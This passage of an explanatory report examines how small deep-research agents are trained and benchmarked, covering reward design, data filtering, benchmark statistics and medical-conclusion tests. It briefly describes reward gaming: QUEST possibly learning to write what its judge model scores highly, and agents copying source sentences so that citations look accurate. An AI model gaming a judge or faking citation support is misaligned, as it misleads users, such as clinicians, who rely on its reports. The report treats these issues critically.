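- They removed 3,378 calls to tools that their agent would not have, mostly a Python interpreter.
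- They cut 15,728 duplicate searches and page visits, which turned up in about two-thirds of the trajectories.
- They dropped trajectories with wrong final answers, which left 9,365.

They then repeated the long trajectories, because long searches are hardest for small models. They included trajectories of 51 to 100 turns twice and longer ones five times, which brought the total to 18,745 without collecting new data. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts on the web, the repetition raised the score from 22.8% to 26.8%.

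Qu and colleagues used far more data, 68,231 trajectories from the same teacher that QUEST used. They also filtered the data, removing any trajectory in which the teacher made the same tool call more than three times. After SFT, their 4B model still tended to repeat searches and reopen pages until it reached the length limit. RL mostly fixed this, and the share of attempts that hit the limit fell from about 28% to 2%.

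### When every attempt fails

RL learns from the differences between attempts. QUEST, LiteResearcher and DR-Venus all build on a method called GRPO, and all three have the model try each question eight times. The basic method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight attempts find the right answer and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempts get an advantage of about 1.7, and training makes their steps more likely. The failures get about −0.6, and their steps become less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

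This happens often with small models. A 4B agent may need a hundred or more correct steps to reach an answer, and Dai and colleagues report that many groups contain no success. Rewards that come rarely and only at the end are called sparse.

In *Fathom-DeepResearch*, Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025) trained an early 4B agent, Fathom-Search-4B, on about 5,000 questions that a model could not answer without searching. They removed questions once the model could reliably solve them. When every attempt at a question failed, they replaced one with a successful attempt from an earlier round, so that the failures could be compared with a success. They also had GPT-4.1 label each search as new or redundant and adjusted the reward accordingly. They write that agents rewarded only for the final answer can drift into making the same tool call over and over.

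LiteResearcher's agent improved with this kind of reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and became less repetitive. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Before each round of RL, Qu and colleagues had the model try every question eight times and kept only those it got right between one and seven times, which removed questions that were too easy or too hard to learn from. When accuracy on GAIA levelled off at about 65%, they chose a broader set of questions, filtered again for the improved model, and allowed longer attempts. Accuracy then rose to about 68%.

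DR-Venus rewards single turns instead of waiting for the final answer. The training program knows the correct answer, so after each turn it can measure how likely the model would be to produce that answer given what it has read so far. The reward for the turn is the change in the logarithm of that probability:

reward for turn *t* = log P(answer after turn *t*) − log P(answer before turn *t*)

For answers of several tokens, P is a kind of average over the tokens. If opening a page raises P from 0.10 to 0.20, the reward for that turn is log 0.20 − log 0.10 = 0.69 (natural log). If the next page is misleading and P falls to 0.15, the reward for that turn is −0.29. The model can still learn that opening the first page was a good idea, even if the attempt ends in a wrong answer.

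Dai and colleagues adjusted this basic scheme. They measure the gain only when the agent opens a page, and share it with the searches that led there, because search results alone often contain little evidence. A turn with a badly formed tool call gets its own penalty, which doesn't affect the rest of the attempt. When correct final answers are rare, the program shrinks the turn rewards so that they don't outweigh the reward for the final answer.

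On BrowseComp, starting from the same model, which scored 26.8% after SFT, ordinary GRPO lowered the score to 25.3% and the new method raised it to 29.1%. These are small differences from single runs, but the new method also did better on the Chinese version of the test. The new method needs a known answer to measure progress towards, so it would not work for report writing.

### Rewards that punish good work

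Some failures have little to do with the agent's reasoning. A search may time out after the agent has asked the right question, or the agent may find the correct answer but leave out a bracket when writing it down. If RL treats such an attempt as a failure, the agent becomes less likely to repeat its good steps. Chen and colleagues found 4B models very sensitive to these failures. Their model drifted towards cautious or repetitive behaviour, and training collapsed in early runs with unreliable tools.

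They chose to discard doubtful attempts rather than work out which steps deserved the blame. Their system filters out three kinds:

- failures caused by timeouts, server errors and other faults outside the model
- failures caused by formatting errors, including repetitive text that runs until the system cuts it off
- very short successes, which teach little, and very long failures, in which the mistake could be anywhere

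When they switched off the filter for formatting or the one for length, performance got worse during training instead of better.

LiteResearcher replaces the unreliable services with a private copy of part of the web, about 32 million pages from more than a million sites, where the agent practises. Qu and colleagues began with about 10 million pages, mostly from Wikipedia and other selected sources. They then ran their training questions through a real search engine and saved the pages that came back, adding 22 million more for about $220 in search fees. For each question, they deleted the page it came from, so the agent had to find the answer some other way.

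During RL, the agent made 73.2 million tool calls in this copy, including 45.8 million searches and 27.4 million page visits. Qu and colleagues estimate that commercial services would have charged between $59,000 and $243,000 for them. Local searches took about 0.15 seconds, roughly a tenth of the usual time, and page visits took 0.17 seconds instead of nearly eight. The team counts the local calls as free, but this leaves out the cost of hardware. The search service alone used about 200 GB of memory as a cache.

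The agent trained on the copy and was then tested on the live web. Its skills carried over, since accuracy on the GAIA benchmark rose along with accuracy in training.

### Long histories

Small models also lose track of long texts sooner than large ones. On BrowseComp, where a question can take more than 20 pages of reading, LiteResearcher's agent often filled its 128,000-token window before it found the answer. It did better with half the window and a second model that summarized each earlier step in one sentence.

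Chen and colleagues focus on how pages are summarised for the agent. When their agent opens a page, it states what it is looking for, and a separate model reads the page and returns a summary. This can go wrong if the agent's request is vague or the summary leaves out the important part. To improve the requests, they included them in RL, so that the agent learns to write ones that lead to correct answers. To improve the summaries, they trained a 4B summariser on summaries by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model.

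They also tried different summarisers with the same agent. Replacing a 14B summariser with GPT-5 raised accuracy on GAIA from 60.1% to 62.1%. After RL, the agent reached 63.9% with the 14B summariser. The team concludes that teaching two models to work together is better than using a stronger summariser. The evidence for that is thin, because the text-only version of GAIA has 103 questions, so the difference between 62.1% and 63.9% is about two questions.

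The summariser adds to the hardware that a "4B agent" needs. At 4 bits per parameter, the agent takes 2 GB and a 14B summariser takes another 7 GB. DR-Venus's tests used a summariser with about 30 billion parameters, which would take about 15 GB. QUEST uses GPT-5-mini as both its summariser and its condenser.

### How much does RL add?

RL raised accuracy on GAIA by 15.7 points for LiteResearcher and 3.8 points for AgentCPM-Explore. DR-Venus's accuracy on GAIA fell by one point after RL, or about one question, but its scores on its five other tests rose by 2 to 6 points.

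Qu and colleagues credit their stable copy of the web for the large gain. That is plausible, but their model also had more room to improve. It scored 55.6% on GAIA after SFT, compared with 65.4% for DR-Venus, which had learned from far fewer but longer examples. DR-Venus may have learned from its cleaner data some of what RL taught LiteResearcher's agent, such as not repeating searches. If so, a team with a small budget should start by improving its examples. DR-Venus's SFT used eight data-centre graphics processors, and its data was free.

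This suggests that RL would probably help QUEST's small versions, but nobody can predict how much from the other three agents, because they learned mainly from questions with one short, checkable answer. AgentCPM-Explore's filters even treat a report in place of a short answer as a formatting error. Of the recipes described here, only QUEST's trains a single small model on both short answers and reports. Fathom uses a second 4B model to turn the search agent's findings into a report with citations.

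## How close do small agents come on questions with one right answer?

Small agents do about as well as the leading proprietary agents of 2025 on easier fact-finding tests. On the hardest web searches, 4B agents from early 2026 found only about half as many answers as those proprietary agents. A 4B agent released in July 2026 nearly matches the 2025 leaders, but newer proprietary models are well ahead of it.

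### Four tests

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about obscure facts. Each gives several clues and asks for the one person or thing that fits them all. One question asks for an author who taught at a university, worked as an editor, has books in more than 20 languages, and had a recurring nightmare about a wolf creature. The author's parents were in the National Rifle Association, and two of the author's three children are adopted.

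Qu and colleagues published their 4B agent's attempt at this question. For more than 100 steps, the agent combined the more common clues and ruled out over 20 people, including Stephen King and J.K. Rowling. It then searched for only the wolf nightmare, found an interview in which the novelist Melissa Marr described it, and checked the other clues on other pages. The attempt took 35 searches and 47 page visits.

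GAIA has shorter research questions. One question is how many patients enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne and the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The agent has to find the trial's entry and copy one number. Some questions come with images or files, so developers of text agents use the 103 without them.

Experts wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to be as hard as possible. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Searching helps less on HLE than on BrowseComp, because an agent may need expert knowledge to understand what it finds.

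WideSearch asks for whole tables of facts. A made-up example is a request for every randomised trial of blood thinners in dialysis patients, with the country, size, drug and bleeding rate of each. The score, called F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's entries that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct entries that the agent found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

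Suppose the full table has 40 entries and the agent fills in 30, of which 24 are correct. Precision is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8, recall is 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6, and F1 is (2 × 0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.69.

Running an agent on thousands of questions is expensive, so Xie and colleagues tested the small versions of QUEST on only part of three of these sets:

| Test | Full set | Questions for the small QUEST models |
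|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 130 |
| GAIA, text only | 103 | 103 |
| HLE, text only | 2,158 | 130 |
| WideSearch | 200 | 100 |

### Does a 2B model match o3?

QUEST's 2B model scored 72.8% on GAIA and 30.3% on HLE, averaged over three runs. Xie and colleagues compare it with two OpenAI systems from 2025. The reasoning model o3 scored 70.5% and 24.9%, and the Deep Research agent scored 67.4% and 26.6%. The 2B model had help from GPT-5-mini, so its scores don't measure a 2B model working alone.

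GAIA is also too small to settle which system is better. Its 103 questions are a sample of all the questions of that kind that someone could ask, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from sample to sample. For a share *p* of *n* questions, it is

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The 2B model's standard error on GAIA is √(0.728 × 0.272 ÷ 103) = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. Its true score probably lies within two standard errors of the measured 72.8%, or between about 64% and 82%. Both OpenAI systems score within that range, as do GPT-5 (76.4%) and QUEST's own 35B model (80.8%).

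The 2B model's lead over o3 is 2.3 points, or between two and three questions. If the two had answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of that difference would be about 6 points, so the 2B model could be anywhere from ten points worse than o3 to almost fifteen points better. Both answered the same questions, which narrows the range somewhat, but calculating by how much would require the results for each question. Averaging three runs reduces the effect of random variation between the agent's attempts, but it does not make the sample of questions larger.

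The evidence therefore suggests only that, on questions like GAIA's, QUEST-2B was roughly as good as a leading proprietary model that was about a year older.

The HLE result is weaker evidence. With 130 questions, the 2B model's score has a standard error of 4.0 points, so its 5.4-point lead over o3 is only about 1.3 standard errors. If the two models were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

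Comparing HLE scores within the QUEST family can also mislead. The 2B model scored higher than QUEST-30B's 24.6%, but Xie and colleagues tested the 30B model on all 2,158 questions and built it on the older Qwen3, while the 2B model started from Qwen3.5. QUEST-35B, which also started from Qwen3.5 and had the full training, scored 37.2% on the full set.

Xie and colleagues report that scores generally rise with model size, but that smaller models score only slightly lower on most of their tests. On GAIA, QUEST-35B leads the 2B model by 8 points. Some of that lead may come from extra training that only the larger model received, although reinforcement learning slightly lowered the 35B model's scores on GAIA and HLE.

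### Where the gap opens

Three other teams used reinforcement learning to train 4B agents that also do well on GAIA. The table lists the scores the teams report, in percent, for these agents and for larger systems. MiroThinker is another open research agent.

| Agent | Parameters | GAIA | HLE | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-Explore | 4B | 63.9 | 19.1 | 24.1 |
| DR-Venus | 4B | 64.4 | not tested | 29.1 |
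| LiteResearcher | 4B | 71.3 | 22.0 | 27.5 |
| MiroThinker | 8B | 66.4 | 21.5 | 31.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30B | 70.9 | 32.9 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 | not public | 76.4 | 35.2 | 54.9 |

On GAIA, the best system in the table scores only 12.5 points higher than the worst. LiteResearcher's agent answers eight more questions correctly than AgentCPM-Explore, which is just over one standard error of the difference.

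BrowseComp separates small agents from large ones much more clearly. GPT-5 found about twice as many answers as the 4B agents, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored 67.8%. Chance can't explain gaps of that size, because the standard error is about 1.3 points for DR-Venus on the full set and 2.2 points for LiteResearcher, which Qu and colleagues tested on 400 of the questions.

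Long searches probably explain much of why two agents can be close on GAIA and far apart on BrowseComp. Suppose one agent takes a sound step 99.5% of the time and another 98% of the time, and a single bad step ruins the attempt. Over 20 steps, the first would succeed 90% of the time and the second 67%. Over 100 steps, those rates would fall to 61% and 13%. Real agents can recover from a bad step, so the effect is weaker in practice.

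Long searches also fill the context window. Halving LiteResearcher's window and summarising its earlier steps raised its BrowseComp score from 20.3% to 27.5%.

Small agents also do worse when they rely on search results without opening the pages. In *DR-Venus*, Dai and colleagues found that across six tests, 29% of the trained agent's tool calls opened a page in attempts that ended with a correct answer, compared with 22% in all attempts. This doesn't prove that opening more pages makes an agent more accurate, since an agent may open more pages once it is on the right track. But a clinician could reasonably distrust an answer if the log shows searches and no page visits.

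The same paper reports scores on two versions of xbench-DeepSearch, another test of web research. On the May 2025 version, DR-Venus scored 74.7% and GPT-5 scored 77.8%. On the October 2025 version, GPT-5 scored 75.0%, while DR-Venus fell to 40.7%. A hospital that looked only at the May results would have seen little difference between the two models.

Gathering complete sets of facts is difficult even for larger open agents. On WideSearch, QUEST-35B scored 60.6%, ahead of GPT-5 at 54.0% but well behind Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.2%. The three other teams did not test their 4B agents on WideSearch, but Dai and colleagues used DeepSearchQA, which also rewards complete answers. On that benchmark, DR-Venus scored 39.6% and GPT-5 scored 79.0%. In medicine, a list that leaves out half the trials could lead to the wrong conclusion.

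Larger agents don't always score higher, though. OpenResearcher, an open agent with 30 billion parameters, scored 26.3% on BrowseComp, less than the smaller DR-Venus. Training can also make an agent good at only one kind of task. DR Tulu, an 8B agent, is good at writing reports, but Xie and colleagues found that it completed only 1.6% of the tasks in Mind2Web 2. QUEST-35B completed 30.7%.

### A stronger 4B agent

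Scores for small agents rose sharply in July 2026 with InternScience's *Agents-A1-4B*. Its developers report 66.8% on BrowseComp, more than twice the score of any earlier 4B agent in the table, and 95.1% on GAIA, or 98 of the 103 questions. Its GAIA score is 22 points higher than QUEST-2B's, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

Much of the improvement came from a better starting model. Qwen3-4B, which the three earlier teams used, scored 1.8% on BrowseComp and 28% on GAIA before training. InternScience lists 47.2% and 58.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, the later version of the same size. If those figures are right, the newer model beat all three earlier agents on BrowseComp before any research training. A hospital choosing a research agent therefore has reason to check which general model the agent is built on.

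InternScience also trained a larger agent, described in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026). That model stores 35 billion parameters and activates about three billion at a time. It scored 75.5% on BrowseComp, 9 points ahead of the 4B version, and 96.0% on GAIA, where the two are level.

The 4B agent improved less on SEAL-0, a set of questions for which web searches tend to return conflicting or misleading results. It scored 45.8%, compared with 41.8% for LiteResearcher, 40.5% for AgentCPM-Explore and 51.4% for GPT-5. Medical searches also often return conflicting sources, so this result may be more relevant to clinical use than the GAIA score.

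Good agents now score so close to the maximum on GAIA that it barely distinguishes between them. Its questions and some of their answers have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. BrowseComp's results are more informative because even strong agents still miss many of its questions.

InternScience has published its test code, so other researchers can check the results. Some of the scores it lists for other developers' models come from those developers' own reports. Such comparisons are rough, because the same model can score very differently with different software around it:

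- DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 63.5% on GAIA in the table in *AgentCPM-Explore* and 75.1% in the one in *DR-Venus*.
- GPT-5's score on BrowseComp is 54.9% in *DR-Venus* and 59.9% in Xie and colleagues' comparison.
- QUEST-35B scored 45.5% on BrowseComp with its own condenser, and 64.6% when the scaffold simply deleted the old history each time the window filled up.

The QUEST result is surprising because Xie and colleagues designed the condenser to keep facts that deletion would lose. Perhaps a fresh start helps an agent that has spent a long time on the wrong candidate. Xie and colleagues also tried to reproduce the scores Alibaba had published for Qwen3.5 with tools, but got consistently lower results even with the settings Alibaba had disclosed. A hospital that connects a small agent to its own search tool will probably get a different score from the published one, and would need to measure it.

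### The leading models in late 2026

Proprietary models improved just as quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported BrowseComp scores of 91.5% for the new model, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, measured 89.0% for Claude Opus 5, with a likely range of 86.2% to 91.3%. OpenAI's figure for Claude Opus 5 falls within that range, even though OpenRouter used a different search set-up.

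The table puts the main BrowseComp results in order of release:

| Model | Released | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 54.9% or 59.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 67.8% |
| DR-Venus (4B) | April 2026 | 29.1% |
| Agents-A1-4B | July 2026 | 66.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% |

By these figures, the best 4B agent was about eight months behind the leading proprietary models when it came out, which is a short delay for a model that fits on a laptop. The gap still matters to someone who relies on the answers. Out of 100 BrowseComp questions, Agents-A1-4B would miss about 33 and GPT-6 Astra 8 or 9.

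The gap on HLE is also large. With tools, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, Claude Opus 5 scored 63.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. QUEST-2B scored 30.3%, about half as much, and InternScience's 35B model scored 47.6%.

### Right at least once in 64 attempts

The highest reported GAIA score for a 4B agent is 97.09% (100 of 103 questions), in *AgentCPM-Explore*. It is not comparable with the other scores because Chen and colleagues let the agent try each question 64 times and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@64. With one attempt at each question, the agent solved 63.9%. The paper's abstract attributes the 97.09% to the finished agent, but a later passage attributes it to the model before reinforcement learning.

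If an agent has the same chance *p* of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Many attempts can therefore make a very unreliable agent look good:

| Chance of success per attempt | At least once in 16 | At least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 20% | 97% | nearly 100% |

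An agent that gets a question wrong 19 times out of 20 would almost certainly "solve" it under this rule, because it needs only one right answer in 64 tries. Lucky guesses count too, so an agent picking at random among ten plausible answers each time would almost always succeed.

The 63.9% is a better guide to what a user would get from AgentCPM-Explore, because a clinician with a real question doesn't have the researchers' answer key to see which of the 64 attempts was right. Taking the most common answer would help with questions the agent usually gets right, but if only three of the 64 attempts were correct, the most common answer would probably be wrong.

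Chen and colleagues argue from this result that 4B models can already solve such problems and mainly lack stability. They suggest training a separate model to judge which attempts are sound. Their argument is plausible for GAIA, where at least one attempt succeeded on nearly every question, which also suggests that small agents could gain a lot from better ways of choosing among their own answers.

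Results on BrowseComp are less hopeful. When Dai and colleagues gave DR-Venus 16 attempts at each question, the share it solved at least once rose from 29.1% to 63.7%. Before reinforcement learning, the agent solved 78.5% of the questions in the Chinese version of the test at least once in 16 attempts. Dai and colleagues compare that with GPT-5's 65.0%, but the comparison is unfair because GPT-5's score does not come from 16 attempts and would probably rise if it did.

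DR-Venus failed all 16 attempts on 36.3% of the English questions. If it had a 29.1% chance on every question, 16 attempts would have solved more than 99% of them. Even a perfect method of choosing among the 16 attempts could not have raised its score above 63.7%, well below what the leading proprietary models now score.

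## Why do small agents fall behind on open-ended work?

Small agents write much weaker research reports than large ones, partly because they are small and partly because their developers have trained them less for the job. QUEST's 2B model roughly matched OpenAI's 2025 agents on GAIA, but it scored only 21.0 on DeepResearch Bench, a test of written reports, while the finished 35B model scored 48.2. Yet DR Tulu, an 8B model trained to write reports, scored about 45. A high score doesn't mean a report's facts are right, though. When researchers checked medical conclusions fact by fact, DR Tulu did worse than a general-purpose model of about the same size.

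### How the tests mark a report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 100 tasks designed to resemble what people ask for. The researchers sorted 44,019 research requests to a chatbot into 22 topics, then had experienced specialists write the tasks with the same mix of topics, half in Chinese and half in English. An agent writes one report per task, and a judge model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores it.

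QUEST's training also used this method, in which the judge scores a report and a reference on four criteria and the result is the report's share of their combined score. Gemini's research agent wrote the references in April 2025. On the benchmark's 100-point scale, a report as good as the reference scores 50.

The formula pushes scores close together. Dividing a score *s* by 100 − *s* gives a rough idea of how many of the reference's points a report earned:

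- OpenAI's 2025 Deep Research agent scored 47.0, and 47 ÷ 53 = 0.89, or nearly nine-tenths of the reference's points.
- QUEST-2B scored 21.0, and 21 ÷ 79 = 0.27, or about a quarter.

An average of 21 could mean poor reports on every task, or fair reports on half the tasks and nothing usable on the others. These would be different problems for someone choosing a model.

The score also doesn't measure whether the sources support the claims. Du and colleagues measure that separately, by having a model list each claim with its link and decide whether the linked page supports it. Gemini's agent averaged 111 supported citations per report and OpenAI's averaged 41, but about a fifth of each agent's citations failed the check. Xie and colleagues give only the quality score for QUEST. *DeepResearch Bench* also scores only the finished report, and *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research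 Agents?* (2025) points out that the report is a poor guide to how well an agent searches and reasons.

LiveResearchBench, the other report test that Xie and colleagues used, has 100 tasks from daily life, business and academia, and scores reports against checklists. Building it took more than 1,500 hours of human work, according to *OpenJarvis* (2026), a study of personal AI on users' own devices that also used the benchmark. As *ScholarGym* (2026) notes, the benchmark's developers concede that checking is costly and noisy without fixed right answers.

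### How much of the gap is size?

Xie and colleagues show the small models' report scores only in charts, but their model cards list the numbers. FriendliAI, a company that hosts open models, reproduces those cards as *QUEST 2B*, *QUEST 4B* and *QUEST 9B*. The scores for the unfinished 35B versions come from *QUEST 35B SFT*, a card on the Ohio State group's own account (osunlp), and from FriendliAI's *Benchmark results*.

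| QUEST version | Training | DeepResearch Bench | LiveResearchBench | Mind2Web 2 | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | SFT | 21.0 | 57.4 | 8.8 | 72.8 |
| 4B | SFT | 22.0 | 62.1 | 24.3 | 77.7 |
| 9B | SFT | 32.6 | 63.5 | 24.4 | 78.6 |
| 35B | SFT | 36.4 | 64.7 | 26.5 | 83.5 |
| 35B | Mid-training and SFT | 39.7 | 65.5 | 29.9 | 83.2 |
| 35B | Mid-training, SFT and RL | 48.2 | 68.2 | 30.7 | 80.8 |

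The fully trained 35B model leads the 2B model by 27 points on DeepResearch Bench, but it also went through mid-training and RL, which the 2B model did not. With SFT alone, the 35B model scored 36.4, so size accounts for about 15 of the 27 points and the extra training for the other 12. The 9B model trails the fully trained 35B model by 16 points, and size accounts for only about 4 of them.

The 2B model comes much closer to larger models on LiveResearchBench. It scored 57.4, slightly above the 56.3 that Xie and colleagues measured for Tongyi DeepResearch, which scored 40.5 on DeepResearch Bench. The gap may be narrower because of the checklists, which could be as generous as the reference-free scoring that Xie and colleagues abandoned in training. The two benchmarks also rank larger models differently. QUEST-30B beat QUEST-35B by 6 points on LiveResearchBench but lost to it by 3 on DeepResearch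 Bench.

Models improve at finding and citing sources at a smaller size than they improve at writing reports. In the 120 tasks of *Mind2Web 2*, an agent must find things that meet exact conditions, and a scoring program checks that the answer is correct and that the cited pages support each statement. The success rate rose from 8.8% at 2B to 24.3% at 4B, while the report score hardly moved. From 4B to 9B, only the report score rose much. OpenAI's Deep Research agent completed 28.0% of the Mind2Web 2 tasks, but with so few tasks, its lead over the 4B model could be chance.

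### What the extra training changed

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the 35B Qwen3.5 model better at most fact-finding tests but worse at writing reports. The training examples may be the reason. Only 4,485 of the 23,920 trajectories ended in a report, and the teacher model that produced them, Tongyi DeepResearch, is a middling report writer, although GPT-5.2 polished its reports before training.

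RL then raised the 35B model's score on DeepResearch Bench from 39.7 to 48.2, enough to pass OpenAI's 2025 agent. Xie and colleagues suspect that training for readable reports weakened the model's general reasoning, which could explain the slightly lower scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. In the model card, they recommend the version without RL to people who only need to evaluate objective tasks, so a hospital that mostly looks up facts might be better off with that version.

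Some of the gain in report scores may be specific to the test. The reward for reports used the same four criteria and formula as DeepResearch Bench, so the model could have learned to write what this kind of judge scores highly. On LiveResearchBench, which scores reports differently, RL added only 2.7 points. The reports are really better only if people would agree with the judge's scores.

### Can a model judge a report?

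Xie and colleagues had four people rank reports from 1 (best) to 4 on all 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks, without knowing which agent wrote them. The annotators considered the same four qualities as the judge. The proprietary agents were the versions available at the time of the study, which were newer than the ones in the benchmark comparisons.

| Agent | Average rank |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1.83 |
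| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 2.09 |
| QUEST | 2.29 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 3.79 |

Tongyi DeepResearch's average rank of 3.79 means it came last in at least 79% of the rankings, since any other place would count as 3 or less. The judge model also scored it about 8 points below QUEST. If people notice an 8-point gap that easily, they would probably notice that the 2B model's reports, which scored 19 points below Tongyi's, are poor. This is only an inference, because the study didn't include QUEST's small versions.

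Du and colleagues also had more than 70 annotators with master's degrees score reports by four agents on the 50 Chinese tasks, with three annotators per task, and the judge's scores followed theirs closely. None of the 16 systems in the paper's main comparison was a small open model. The judge may be less reliable on mistakes typical of small models, such as repetition or a report that stops halfway.

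Changing the judge changes some results. During RL, a 4B version of Qwen3 judged QUEST's reports. Xie and colleagues took three reports for each of 45 tasks and had GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI, rank them as well. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which for three reports is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ 3

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for completely reversed ones. The two judges ranked the reports identically on 28 tasks, swapped one pair on 12 and swapped two pairs on 5. The average tau was (28 × 1 + 12 × ⅓ − 5 × ⅓) ÷ 45 = 0.67. They agreed on the order of 113 of the 135 pairs, or 84%, and disagreed mostly on reports with similar scores. A judge like this can tell a good report from a bad one, but it is much less useful for choosing between two good ones.

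Comparing scores across papers adds another source of error. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) ran DeepResearch Bench with GPT-5.5 as the judge instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a difference of two or three points between its agent and another paper's might come from the judge.

Neither the judges nor the annotators checked whether the reports were true. Xie and colleagues asked their annotators about readability, insight, comprehensiveness and instruction following, and someone without medical training can rate a report highly on all four even when its advice is wrong.

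### An 8B model that writes good reports

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen3-8B, an older model than those behind QUEST's small versions. With search tools but no further training, Qwen3-8B scored 18.2 on DeepResearch Bench. Supervised fine-tuning on about 16,000 trajectories from GPT-5 raised the score to 39.0, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45.4 (45.5 in Xie and colleagues' comparison). Across four tests of long answers, including one on health, DR Tulu averaged 65.6 and OpenAI's agent averaged 64.9.

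The RL stage used only questions that need long answers, and the scoring criteria changed as the model improved. For each question, the process works roughly like this:

1. A program searches the web, and GPT-4.1 writes a starting set of criteria from what it finds.
2. DR Tulu attempts the question several times.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the attempts and proposes new criteria. Some reward a useful finding that only some attempts contain. Others penalise bad habits, such as copying sentences from a source to make the citations look accurate.
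4. GPT-4.1-mini scores every attempt on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. The program drops criteria on which all the attempts got the same score, and keeps those on which the scores differ most.

For the question about blood thinners in dialysis patients, a starting criterion might be that the answer mentions the trial that stopped early. If one attempt also finds a later analysis pooling several trials, GPT-4.1 could add a criterion for that. Once every attempt mentions the early stop, that criterion no longer helps the model learn and can be dropped from the set that changes during training.

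Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) took 136 GPU-hours, while the final reinforcement learning (RL) run took 27,000, equivalent to sixteen data-centre GPUs running for ten weeks. A hospital could afford to repeat the SFT, which produced most of the improvement on DeepResearch Bench, but probably not the RL.

DR Tulu writes good reports but does poorly on tasks with exact conditions. It scored 1.6% on Mind2Web 2, or about two of the 120 tasks, against OpenAI's 28.0%. Even QUEST-2B scored 8.8%, although its score on reports was less than half of DR Tulu's. Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu to cite the exact passage behind each claim, but a Mind2Web 2 task can fail over a single missing item or condition. A report can leave out a great deal and still read well.

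### Getting medical conclusions right

In medicine, a well-sourced overview is only useful if it reaches the right conclusion. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this using Cochrane reviews, in which experts gather the studies on a clinical question, judge their quality and write a conclusion. The paper's benchmark, SciConBench, had 9,214 questions by October 2026. Each asks an agent to answer a review's question in one paragraph, and the answer is compared with the review's own conclusion.

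A model splits both conclusions into atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information. A judge model then compares them. Recall is the share of the reference's facts that the agent's conclusion covers. Precision also penalises contradictions:

precision = share of facts the review supports × (1 − share of facts the review contradicts)

Suppose an agent writes a paragraph on apixaban and warfarin that contains 16 facts. The review supports 5 of them, contradicts 1, and does not mention the other 10. Precision is the share supported times the share not contradicted, or 5/16 × 15/16 = 0.29. If the paragraph covers 3 of the reference's 10 facts, recall is 0.30, and F1, which combines precision and recall as in WideSearch, is also about 0.30.

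The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with two doctors about as often as they agreed with each other. The doctors gave the same label to 69% of the facts when checking precision and 83% when checking recall, so even experts find the labeling difficult. The doctors spent about six minutes on each fact, which explains why so few studies check long answers by hand.

An agent with web access can simply find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusion. To prevent this, Jung and colleagues built a "clean room", software that removes Cochrane pages, anything with the review's title, and search results published after the review. They tested agents on 268 reviews published after January 2025. The table gives F1 for some of the agents:

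| Agent | No tools | Tools, with the review available | Tools in the clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu (8B) | not tested | 0.175 | 0.145 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.228 | 0.389 | 0.248 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |

The study could reliably detect differences of about 0.037 or more. In the clean room, tools raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by only 0.020, so they may not have helped it at all. They didn't clearly help the larger models either. The 9B model scored 0.089 below o3-deep-research, a real difference, but above Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 0.194.

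No agent did well. The experts' own conclusions scored 0.95 when Jung and colleagues submitted them as answers. In September 2026 they tested newer models on 185 recent reviews, again in the clean room. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and six others, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. These scores somewhat understate the agents' accuracy, because a true statement counts against an agent if the review's summary doesn't contain it.

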